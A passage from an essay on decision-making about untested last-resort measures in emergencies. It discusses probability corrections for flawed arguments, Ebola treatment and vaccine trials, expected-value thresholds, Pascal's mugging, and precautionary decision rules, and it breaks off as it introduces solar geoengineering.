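This approach was developed for reports that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

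Very high estimates go down for the same reason. Suppose engineers calculate that a remedy has a 0.95 chance of working, and there is a 0.2 chance that their argument has a serious flaw. If it does, we know little more about this remedy than about any other new candidate, so we might use a base rate of 0.1. The corrected efficacy is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.78

The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest assessing the theory, the model built from it and the calculations separately. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. The true share with serious flaws is higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained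 errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying. People preparing an emergency measure under pressure, with no earlier use to check against, probably make more serious mistakes than researchers do in published work. The 0.2 above is a guess, but 0.001 would be very hard to defend.

The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in 1954, shows how a model can fail even in a mature science with expert staff. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout spread over part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. The designers understood the underlying physics, but no earlier experience had revealed the omission.

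A second argument for the remedy helps if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a 0.2 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 0.04, and the corrected efficacy rises from 0.78 to about 0.92. Arguments from two teams that use the same data and theory don't provide this benefit, because one mistake could invalidate both.

The correction's weakness, as its authors admit, is that the probability of X if the argument is flawed is often little more than a guess. For a remedy, though, even a rough guess is better than leaving the term out, which amounts to assuming that the engineers can't be wrong.

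A government that tried all these methods on one remedy could easily get estimates from 0.1 to 0.8. That range includes the break-even efficacy of 0.40, so one adviser could reasonably recommend acting and another holding back.

### Testing during the emergency

A trial is sometimes still possible after the emergency has begun, if the remedy can go to some people or places before others. Researchers attempted several trials during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, amid a dispute about whether such trials were ethical.

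In 2014 there was no proven drug or vaccine for Ebola, and doctors estimated that about 70 per cent of infected people were dying. Adebamowo and colleagues argued in *Randomised controlled trials for Ebola* (2014) that it was wrong to insist on giving some patients only conventional care when it left them so likely to die and a new drug offered some hope. They favoured trial designs in which every patient could receive the experimental treatment. Cox, Borio and Temple, officials at the US drug regulator, replied in *Evaluating Ebola Therapies* (2014) that without a control group nobody could separate the effect of a drug from that of better nursing, fluids and earlier treatment. A drug could also do harm, and doctors might not notice if most of their patients were dying anyway.

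The review *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease* found eight non-randomised studies of treatments and only one randomised trial. In one of the eight, 84 patients received blood plasma from survivors, and in another, 111 took the flu drug favipiravir. According to *Ebola virus disease and critical illness*, researchers compared both groups with earlier patients and found no clear improvement in survival. Critics found the favipiravir result hard to interpret because the earlier patients might have differed in other ways.

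The randomised trial tested ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies. According to *Treatment of Ebola Virus Disease*, ZMapp had protected infected monkeys from death even when treatment started five days after infection. From March 2015, patients received either standard care or standard care plus ZMapp. The design partly answered the ethical objection, because if an interim analysis showed that ZMapp worked, it would become part of standard care for every later patient, and researchers could test the next drug against that new standard.

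Researchers testing ZMapp planned for 200 patients, but the epidemic was fading and they enrolled only 72. Among those they could analyse, 8 of 36 patients on ZMapp died (22 per cent), compared with 13 of 35 on standard care alone (37 per cent). The researchers calculated a 91.2 per cent probability that ZMapp was better, short of the 97.5 per cent they had required in advance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in death rates ran from 36 percentage points lower with ZMapp to 7 points higher.

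The control group was useful even though the result was unclear. Patients who didn't receive ZMapp died at about half the 70 per cent rate estimated earlier. Comparing the 22 per cent death rate among treated patients with that estimate would therefore have made the drug look much more effective than it did against the control group.

According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's *Ebola Drug ZMapp Could Be Effective in Treatment*, James Neaton, one of the trial's statisticians, said the data were sufficient for experts to recommend ZMapp for emergency use in a future epidemic. That choice is defensible for a patient with no better option, but it also limited later research because doctors came to treat ZMapp as standard care. When researchers ran a larger trial, called PALM, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018, they compared three other drugs with ZMapp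 and gave no group standard care alone.

PALM enrolled 681 patients. About half of those on ZMapp died, compared with 33.5 and 35.1 per cent on two newer antibody drugs, according to *Filovirus Neutralising Antibodies*. Comparing the newer drugs with ZMapp's 22 per cent death rate in the earlier trial would have made them look worse than ZMapp, when they were better. Mulangu and colleagues (2019), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Ebola Virus Disease Therapeutics*, concluded that sound and ethical research is possible during an outbreak. But because every patient in PALM received an experimental drug, the trial could not show whether ZMapp was better than no drug.

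Researchers testing an Ebola vaccine in Guinea in 2015 found another way to have a control group. Whenever doctors confirmed a new case, staff listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, together called a "ring". They then randomly assigned the whole ring to be vaccinated either immediately or after 21 days. Everyone eligible would be offered the vaccine, and the waiting rings served as the comparison. Recruiting around new cases also put the trial where infection was most likely, which mattered because the epidemic was shrinking.

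Henao-Restrepo and colleagues (2017) reported the final results in *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*. They counted cases from the tenth day, to exclude people infected before the vaccine could protect them. They found no cases among the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately, in 51 rings, and 16 among those eligible in the 47 delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was therefore 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 69 to 100). This comparison is somewhat generous to the vaccine, because it sets people who accepted vaccination against everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including some who would have refused. When the researchers included all eligible people on both sides, the estimate was lower and its interval included zero. They stopped delaying vaccination for new rings after an interim analysis in July 2015 favoured the vaccine.

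The delay made the trial easier to accept but left an ethical problem, because people in the delayed rings faced a real risk for three weeks. Whether that risk was justified depends on how likely it seemed beforehand that the vaccine would work, and on how many lives the trial's result could later save. That number can be large for a vaccine that will be used in future outbreaks, but if people will use a measure only once, the result can help only those whom the measure has not yet reached.

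A government could copy the delayed design if its last resort works region by region. It would use the measure first in places chosen at random and watch the others for a few days. The ZMapp trial began about a year after health officials recognised the epidemic and then ran short of patients, so the government would need to write its plan before the emergency. If it has to use the measure everywhere at once, it will have no comparison group.

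## Choosing by expected value

Using a last resort has a lower expected loss than not using it if the probability of the threat is above a certain value, called the threshold probability.

### Deriving the threshold

As before, the calculation uses p, e and d (the chance that the ordinary defences would have been enough). It also uses C, the loss the measure causes, and L, the loss if nothing stops the threat.

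A government that holds back loses L only if the threat is real and the ordinary defences fail. Its expected loss is

p(1 − d)L

A government that acts loses C whatever happens, and L as well if the threat is real and the measure fails. Its expected loss is

C + p(1 − e)L

Acting is better when the second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both leaves C < p(e − d)L, and dividing by (e − d)L gives

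p > C / ((e − d)L)

The division is valid only if e is greater than d. If the measure is no more likely than the ordinary defences to stop the threat, holding back is better no matter how likely the threat is.

Medicine has used a rule of this kind for half a century. Pauker and Kassirer (1975), in *Therapeutic Decision Making*, derived it for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. B is the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above

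1 / (1 + B/H)

In our example, d is zero. If the threat is real, the measure cuts the expected loss from 100 to 60, so B is 40. If there is no threat, the measure does 20 in damage, so H is 20. B/H is then 2, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third, the same as 20/(0.6 × 100).

Clinicians often apply such thresholds by intuition. They may treat suspected malaria even when the diagnosis is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. A last resort can be as urgent as treating malaria and as harmful as chemotherapy, which makes it harder to rely on intuition instead of calculating the threshold.

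*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) measures a treatment's benefit against leaving the patient untreated, so recoveries that would have happened anyway don't count in the treatment's favour. This is why our formula subtracts d from e. The paper also lets patients give side effects more weight than equal harm from the disease. A government that considers deaths it causes twice as bad as deaths it fails to prevent could double C, which would raise the threshold in the example from one third to two thirds.

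They also warn against counting the same doubt twice. Suppose advisers call the threat "real" if it will cause a catastrophe unless somebody stops it, and put the probability that it is real at 0.5. If the advisers then halve L because the catastrophe might not happen, the threshold again doubles to two thirds, but this time the doubling is a mistake because the 0.5 already includes that doubt.

The original medical rule left out the possibility that the treatment fails. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) includes that possibility and finds that thresholds rise, sometimes substantially. In the example, a measure certain to work would have a threshold of 0.20 instead of 0.33.

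Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds two thresholds, between which testing first is worthwhile. The earlier section described an investigation that is right 80 per cent of the time. If it were free and immediate, it would be worth doing only when p is between 0.11 and 0.67. Both ministries' estimates lie outside that range, where the result could not change the decision.

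### Beating the defences that the measure destroys

With no working defences, the best estimate of p is above the threshold of one third, so the government should act.

Now suppose that the ordinary defences would stop a real threat three times in ten. The threshold becomes 20/(0.3 × 100), or two thirds, and the expected loss from holding back falls to 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. The government should now hold back, although the threat is just as likely as before and the measure just as good.

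| Chance that ordinary defences suffice (d) | Threshold probability | Expected loss from holding back | Expected loss from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.5 | never act | 25 | 40 |

The last column doesn't change because the formula assumes that the measure destroys the ordinary defences or makes them useless. A general power cut, for example, might leave the people fighting the threat unable to work. If the defences survived and worked independently of the measure, a real threat would have to get past both. With d at 0.3, the expected loss from acting would then be 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 = 34, slightly less than the 35 from holding back.

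A measure that leaves the existing defences intact only has to add enough protection to justify its damage. If it destroys them, it must also make up for the protection they would have given. At p = 0.5, its efficacy must exceed theirs by more than 0.40 to justify the damage, so a measure that replaces defences with a 0.3 chance of success needs an efficacy above 0.70. People who compare a drastic measure with doing nothing ignore the defences it would destroy, so they are likely to overrate it.

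### A choice made only once

Many people feel that an average is irrelevant to a choice they will never repeat. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, described offering his lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such bets. That sounds sensible, since a hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

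Samuelson proved that the two answers are inconsistent for anyone who maximises expected utility (utility measures how good an outcome is for that person) and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, such a person would refuse the hundredth if they could. The hundredth toss therefore makes the series worse for them, and the same reasoning applies to the 99th and so on back to the first. Repetition makes a loss less likely, but it raises the largest possible loss to $10,000. To reduce the risk, the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1.

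The condition about wealth matters, as Samuelson noted. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reports that Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, and others found cases in which people who maximise expected utility would refuse one bet but accept many. Where the condition does hold, though, repetition can't turn a bad bet into a good one, so it can't explain why a good bet is good.

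The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1981 that long-run reasoning doesn't carry over to short-run choices. She simulated 100 businesses that each sold the St Petersburg gamble a million times at $100 a play. In this gamble, the buyer tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every tail. The average payout is infinite, so the seller's expected loss is infinite at any price, yet 90 of the businesses ended in profit. Lopes had a point about gambles like this one, whose average depends on prizes that almost nobody wins. Our example has no such rare outcomes, since its largest loss is 120 and has a probability of 0.20.

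Tversky and Bar-Hillel (1983), in *Risk*, criticised Lopes's argument and suggested that people judge risky choices by gains and losses from a reference point, so that changing the point can reverse their preferences. Given the same table of outcomes, ministers who compare the measure with life today see a certain loss of 20, while those who compare it with the catastrophe see a chance to save 80.

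Somebody who rejects averages also needs another rule, and a natural one is to choose whichever option will probably turn out better. In the example this means holding back, which turns out better with probability 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. But Samuelson showed that following this rule also means accepting a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars against a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. The rule can also rank options in a circle. Suppose X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y is no bet at all, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but it also ranks Z above X, because Z turns out better than X about three times in four.

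The standard defence of expected utility applies even to a gamble someone will face only once, because it doesn't rely on long-run averages. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that expected utility follows from a few conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between gambles. The person can rank any two gambles and never ranks them in a circle. No outcome is so good or bad that its probability stops mattering. The last condition, called independence, is that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, if the other 70 per cent is the same in both. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. *Rational decision making in medicine* calls expected utility the only known theory of choice that satisfies all the axioms. Critics can still reject an axiom, usually independence.

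The theorem is about utility, which need not be proportional to lives or money. A country that could survive a loss of 100 but would collapse after a loss of 120 should count the larger loss as much more than 20% worse. In the example with no defences, acting remains better as long as the government considers the catastrophe combined with a failed measure less bad than a loss of 170. I think the worry about one-off choices can change how bad we consider each outcome, but it isn't a reason to stop weighting outcomes by their probability.

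### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The threshold falls as L rises, so anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe could seemingly justify almost any measure. With C at 20 and e − d at 0.6, raising L from 100 to 100 million lowers the threshold from one in three to one in three million.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a story called "Pascal's Mugging" in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with an enormous reward. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Hiller and Hasan respond in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) by adapting an old objection to Pascal's wager, that there are many possible gods to bet on. If giving the mugger the wallet might lead to a vast reward, keeping it might too.

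For a last resort, the corresponding possibility is that the measure itself causes the catastrophe. Let q be the probability that it adds in this way. Acting is then better only if

p(e − d) − q > C/L

As L grows, C/L shrinks towards zero, so ordinary costs become negligible and the measure is worth using only if p(e − d) is greater than q. Suppose the threat has a one in a million chance of being real and e − d is 0.6. A measure with a one in a million chance of causing the same catastrophe then isn't worth using, however large L is.

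Economists have had a related dispute over climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) proved what he called the dismal theorem. Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve whose width people have to estimate from limited data. Because the curve might be wider than they think, they have to give extreme outcomes more probability than they would if they knew its width, which gives the distribution a "fat tail". As disasters get larger, their probability falls like a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors rises exponentially. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected benefit of passing one guaranteed unit of consumption to the future is infinite, no matter how much data people have.

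Assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum removes the infinity, but Weitzman pointed out that the answer then depends on the minimum. In his model, the minimum is derived from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. Nobody knows whether they value survival at closer to 100 or 1,000 times their consumption. At 1,000 times, they should give up 83 per cent of consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of the end, while the same formulas give 33 per cent at 100 times.

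In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. The tail must also be very fat. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that the largest were too rare to make the expectation infinite, unless people are more averse to risk than studies normally find. He also argued that ice-core records put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

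His most useful point for last resorts is that the theorem contains no policy. If no asteroid defence could stop the very worst collisions, their size has no bearing on whether to build one. Similarly, the factor e − d in our formula makes the loss from a threat count in favour of a measure only as far as the measure would reduce it. Weitzman thought that remedies could have fat tails too. He wanted much more research on geoengineering, such as putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as an emergency response to runaway warming, but warned that its side effects were largely unknown.

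The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities people should consider at all. Nordhaus suggests checking whether the best choice changes as less likely events are included. For example, planners deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings could first consider earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year, then 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent. If the best distance soon stops changing, they can use it. If it keeps growing, the analysis has no stable answer and the decision depends on which cut-off they choose.

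Some philosophers think we should accept even the extreme cases. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) uses "fanaticism" for the view that any certain benefit, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse, because people who reject fanaticism must sometimes let their choice depend on distant events they can't affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt.

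Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to find a middle position. In their example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1 per cent. Each looks good, but after 50,000 swaps the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹. They call a theory reckless if it recommends the whole series, and timid if it rejects some swap that offers a vast gain for a tiny extra risk. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

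The paradox also applies to losses. A government could avoid recklessness by putting an upper limit on how bad it considers any catastrophe to be. But near that limit, it would rather risk a catastrophe a million times larger than accept a slightly higher chance of the smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is any such limit, since extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they add up.

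I don't think this dispute is settled, but most decisions on a last resort don't depend on it. Acting on a 50 or 5 per cent chance of disaster doesn't require fanaticism. The dispute matters when p is so small that no evidence could support one figure over another a hundred times smaller, and then people usually can't show that p(e − d) is greater than q either.

### Where the numbers come from

A more ordinary objection is that the numbers are made up. This is partly true for an unprecedented threat and an untried remedy, but the threshold reduces how much people have to invent. If the threshold is one third, they only need to judge whether p is above it, not whether p is 0.45 or 0.60. Pauker and Kassirer recommended their method partly for examining how "soft" clinical data affect a decision.

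A sensitivity analysis takes this further by changing the inputs to see when the decision changes. In the example with no defences, these are the break-even values if the other inputs stay the same:

| Input | Best estimate | Acting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the threat (p) | 0.5 | above 0.33 |
| Efficacy (e) | 0.6 | above 0.40 |
| Chance that ordinary defences suffice (d) | 0 | below 0.20 |
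| Loss from the measure (C) | 20 | below 30 |
| Loss from an unstopped threat (L) | 100 | above 67 |

This table shows an adviser which disputes to settle first. Whether the defences have a one in four chance of working is more urgent than whether L is 100 or 150. Some disagreements don't change the decision. If L were 700, the threshold would be just under 5 per cent, so the ministries with estimates of 10 and 90 per cent would both favour acting.

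Changing one input at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. If p is 0.45, e is 0.5 or d is 0.1, with the others at their best estimates, acting is still better. With all three values at once, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.45 × 0.4 × 100 = 18 at a cost of 20, and the government should not act.

The estimates of threat and efficacy can also be related. Suppose the ministry that puts the threat at 90 per cent thinks it would be hard to stop, and gives the measure a 0.4 chance of working. The other ministry puts the threat at 10 per cent and gives the measure a 0.8 chance. Averaging each estimate across the ministries gives the same 0.5 and 0.6 as before, and multiplying those gives a 0.30 chance that the threat is real and the measure works. But the ministries' own figures for that chance are 0.36 and 0.08, which average 0.22. The expected loss from acting is then 48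 instead of 40, barely below the 50 from holding back. The cabinet needs to know how likely the measure is to work if the threat is real, and the estimate of the more pessimistic ministry should count for more there because it gives the threat a much higher probability.

Analysts can deal with both problems by varying the inputs together. A sensitivity analysis still gives no evidence about which values are plausible. It shows that efficacy matters, but not whether it is closer to 0.1 or 0.8.

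Varying the inputs also won't reveal a mistake in the model. Someone who left the ordinary defences, d, out of the formula would not discover the omission by varying p, e, C and L. Weitzman gives an example from climate economics. Two formulas for the damage from T degrees of warming multiply consumption by 1/(1 + γT²) and by exp(−γT²). With γ at 0.004, both put the loss at about 2.5 per cent for 2.5°C and between 9 and 10 per cent for 5°C. At 20°C, the first gives a loss of 62 per cent and the second 80 per cent. The data from small amounts of warming fit both formulas, so an economist who picked one and varied only γ would miss the disagreement.

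If the ministries disagree only about p, the split cabinet also has the same expected loss as a unanimous one that holds their average estimate, because the expected loss depends only on that average. A cabinet that thinks the two cases call for different decisions has to keep the estimates separate and use a rule that works with a set of probabilities.

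## Choosing by precaution

A government that doesn't trust its probability estimates can ignore them or use a range of them, and choose the option whose worst case is least bad. But "worst case" can mean the worst outcome, the worst mistake or the worst average, and in the example these lead to different decisions.

### Three worst-case rules

Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A government that follows it holds back here, because it can lose at most 100 by holding back but 120 by acting, if the threat is real and the measure fails. It would still hold back if the measure added a loss of only 1, because 101 is more than 100, or if the measure had a 99 per cent chance of working. As long as a government that holds back can lose no more than the threat would destroy, maximin rules out every remedy that might fail and adds a loss of its own.

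Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the loss suffered minus the smallest loss possible in the circumstances. If the threat is real and the measure would have worked, a government that held back loses 100 when it could have lost 20, so its regret is 80. A government that acts has a regret of 20 if the measure fails or there is no threat. Since 20 is less than 80, the government should act under this rule.

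In general, the largest regret is L − C for holding back and C for acting, so minimax regret favours acting whenever C is less than half the threatened loss L. This holds however unlikely the measure is to work, as long as it could. With an efficacy of 0.01, the rule still favours acting, although the expected loss from acting is then 69.5, compared with 50 for holding back.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a similar case, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. Hansson set the loss from the lake's death at 12 and the harm to animals that drink the treated water at 5. Under maximin, people choose the option with the smallest worst loss, so they leave the lake alone (12 against 17). Under minimax regret,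 they choose the option that could fall least short of the best choice, so they treat it (5 against 7). Hansson thought that leaving the lake alone was the precautionary choice, because precaution means avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret, because it gives some weight to the benefits that a cautious person gives up.

Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, describe a third rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected loss under every set of probabilities that seems credible, then picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. Suppose advisers can say only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8 and e is between 0.3 and 0.8. The highest expected loss from holding back is 0.8 × 100 = 80. The highest from acting is 20 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 =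 76, so the government should act. If the lowest credible value of e were below 0.25, it should hold back.

| Rule | What it compares | Holding back | Acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Largest loss | 100 | 120 | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 80 | 20 | Act |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | Largest expected loss | 80 | 76 | Act |

In this example, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives the same answer as the expected-value threshold with the highest credible p and the lowest credible e. It also distinguishes between the two cabinets that expected value treats alike. With e at 0.6, acting is better by 10 (40 against 50) if everyone agrees that p is 0.5, but by 34 (56 against 90) if one ministry puts p at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. But the calmer ministry's estimate then has no effect, so a ministry could get its way by exaggerating its fears.

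Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme method that gives each estimate some weight but penalises high expected losses more than proportionally. One version squares each ministry's expected loss, averages the squares and takes the square root. Holding back then scores 64 and acting 43. Acting still leads by a wider margin than in the unanimous cabinet, but both ministries' estimates affect the result.

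### Why cautious rules disagree

Under maximin, the comparison depends on the case in which the threat is real and the measure fails. The catastrophe then happens whatever the government does, so the options differ only by the 20 wasted on the measure. Under minimax regret, a disaster that nobody could have prevented causes no regret, so the comparison depends on the case in which the measure would have worked. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule counts both cases, weighted by the least favourable credible probabilities.

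The best choice under minimax regret can also change when people notice a new possibility. Suppose the ordinary defences might have stopped the threat, but the government destroys them by using a measure that then fails. It loses 120 when it could have lost nothing. The largest regret from acting is now 120, compared with 80 for holding back, so the government should hold back. This is true however small the measure's cost C is, because L + C is always more than L − C.

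Adding an option that nobody would choose can still change the result. If a second remedy costs 30 and would work only where the first would fail, the largest regrets, with no ordinary defences, become 80 for holding back, 90 for the first remedy and 110 for the second. The choice therefore changes from using the first remedy to using neither. This is a problem when deciding on a last resort, because people working in a hurry rarely have a complete list of options.

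Minimax regret may still be useful when people disagree. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied it to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. They combined six climate models with seven discount rates, which determine how much less a loss counts if it happens later. For each policy, they found the largest shortfall from the best policy across the 42 combinations, then chose the policy for which that shortfall was smallest. The chosen policy used a low discount rate of 2 per cent and kept peak warming below 2°C in seven of nine versions of the calculation. They suggest that people with incompatible values might accept such a policy because it limits how badly it can turn out by anyone's standards. However, they were comparing amounts of emission cuts, which a government can adjust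 later.

Theorists also disagree about whether ignorance is a good reason for caution. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy a few conditions must act as if they had a single probability for every event. One condition, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same result when some event happens, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped this condition and assumed instead that people like to hedge between equally good uncertain options. Heal and Millner think that for climate policy, acting as if we had knowledge that we lack is "at best bold, and at worst dishonest". People who keep Savage's conditions can reply that consistency requires inventing a probability.

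*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for caution. One is a dislike of unknown probabilities, and the other is that bad outcomes deserve extra attention even when their probabilities are known. It finds the second a better basis for precaution. If that is right, a government could remain cautious about a last resort even after experts agree on p and e.

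### The precautionary principle

Caution usually enters law as the precautionary principle. The principle developed from German environmental policy of the 1970s, and by 2003 versions of it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the passage on scientific doubt quoted earlier. This version is weak because it only rejects one argument for delay. It also covers only cost-effective measures, so it is little help with a last resort, when the government is still trying to find out whether the measure is cost-effective.

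The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, goes further. It says that people should take precautions even if cause and effect are not fully established, and that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) criticised an even stronger form, which requires governments to regulate anything that might harm people or the environment, however weak the evidence and however great the expense.

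Sunstein objected that this strong form forbids everything, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from unsafe ones, but other patients may die while they wait for a drug that works. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. He argued that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, for example, and tend to believe that nature is harmless.

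Defenders reply that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the possible harms from regulating and not regulating are usually far from equal. This is a good answer for many chemicals, but a weaker one for a last resort, where using it and not using it both carry severe dangers.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, also defends the strong form because its burden of proof makes firms research the risks of their products. The people developing an emergency measure could face the same burden years before anyone needed the measure. Once the emergency has begun, they may not have time to meet it, and the decision would then go to whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof.

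### Three repairs

Stephen Gardiner's repair limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably
- the decision-makers care little about doing better than the outcome that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes
- those outcomes are realistic

The last condition excludes far-fetched threats, and Hopster notes that scholars of the principle seem to agree on it, whatever else they dispute. Buying insurance, for example, meets all four conditions because it costs little and prevents ruin.

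An untested remedy does not meet these conditions. The second requires an option with an acceptable guaranteed outcome, and in the example neither option has one, because the government may lose 100 by holding back and 120 by acting. Gardiner's version therefore does not apply. Steel makes a related criticism in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe with almost no downside, other decision rules recommend it too, so we can't learn from these easy cases what to do in harder ones.

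Steel's own version of the principle can be adjusted for how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and which precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

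Suppose a government adopts this version of the precautionary principle: "if there is some scientific evidence that something may cause a loss of 50 or more, prevent it". The threat in the example meets that description, but the measure does not, because it does damage of 20. This version is therefore consistent and supports using the measure. If the government replaces "a loss of 50 or more" with Rio's "serious or irreversible damage", the measure also meets the description, and the principle no longer supports using it.

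The same thing happens if there is some evidence that the measure could itself cause a catastrophe. The government would then have to raise the standard of evidence to a level that the threat meets and the danger from the measure does not. If there is no such level, the principle cannot justify the measure. Steel says pre-emptive war might fail this test, and uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an illustration.

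This seems to be the most useful of the three repairs, because it holds the threat and the remedy to the same standard of evidence. But neither consistency nor efficiency, as Steel defines them, requires the precaution to have a good chance of working, so a cheap but useless remedy could pass both. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* adds that Steel leaves "catastrophic" and "irreversible" too vague. The verdict in the example depends on both terms.

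Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes judging an option by a weighted average of its worst and best plausible outcomes. The worst case gets a weight α between 0 and 1, and the best case gets 1 − α. Officials then have to decide what the best and worst plausible outcomes are and how pessimistic to be, which determines α.

If we apply this to single outcomes in the example, holding back scores 100α and acting scores 120α + 20(1 − α), or 20 + 100α. Acting is worse by 20 at every level of pessimism because its best and worst outcomes are both 20 worse than those of holding back. The calculation leaves out the 80 that the measure could save.

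Farber's method makes more sense when each case is a set of probabilities with its own expected loss. With the earlier ranges for p and e, the expected loss is between 20 and 80 for holding back and between 24 and 76 for acting. The weighted loss is then 20 + 60α for holding back and 24 + 52α for acting, so acting is better if α is above 0.5. Here, a more pessimistic government is more willing to use the drastic measure.

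Farber also applied the method to climate change. He supposed that warming might bring a benefit of $1 trillion or a loss of $1,000 trillion, and gave the loss a weight of only 0.01. The result was still a loss of about $9 trillion, which he took as support for a serious investment in cutting emissions. It would be worth paying up to that amount to remove the danger completely. Evaluating a remedy that might fail or do damage itself requires separate estimates of its best and worst outcomes.

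### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space. In one widely studied form, aircraft would release reflective particles in the stratosphere. Nobody has done this at scale. The dangers of climate change and of SRM can each trigger the precautionary principle, so SRM is a good test of the repairs.

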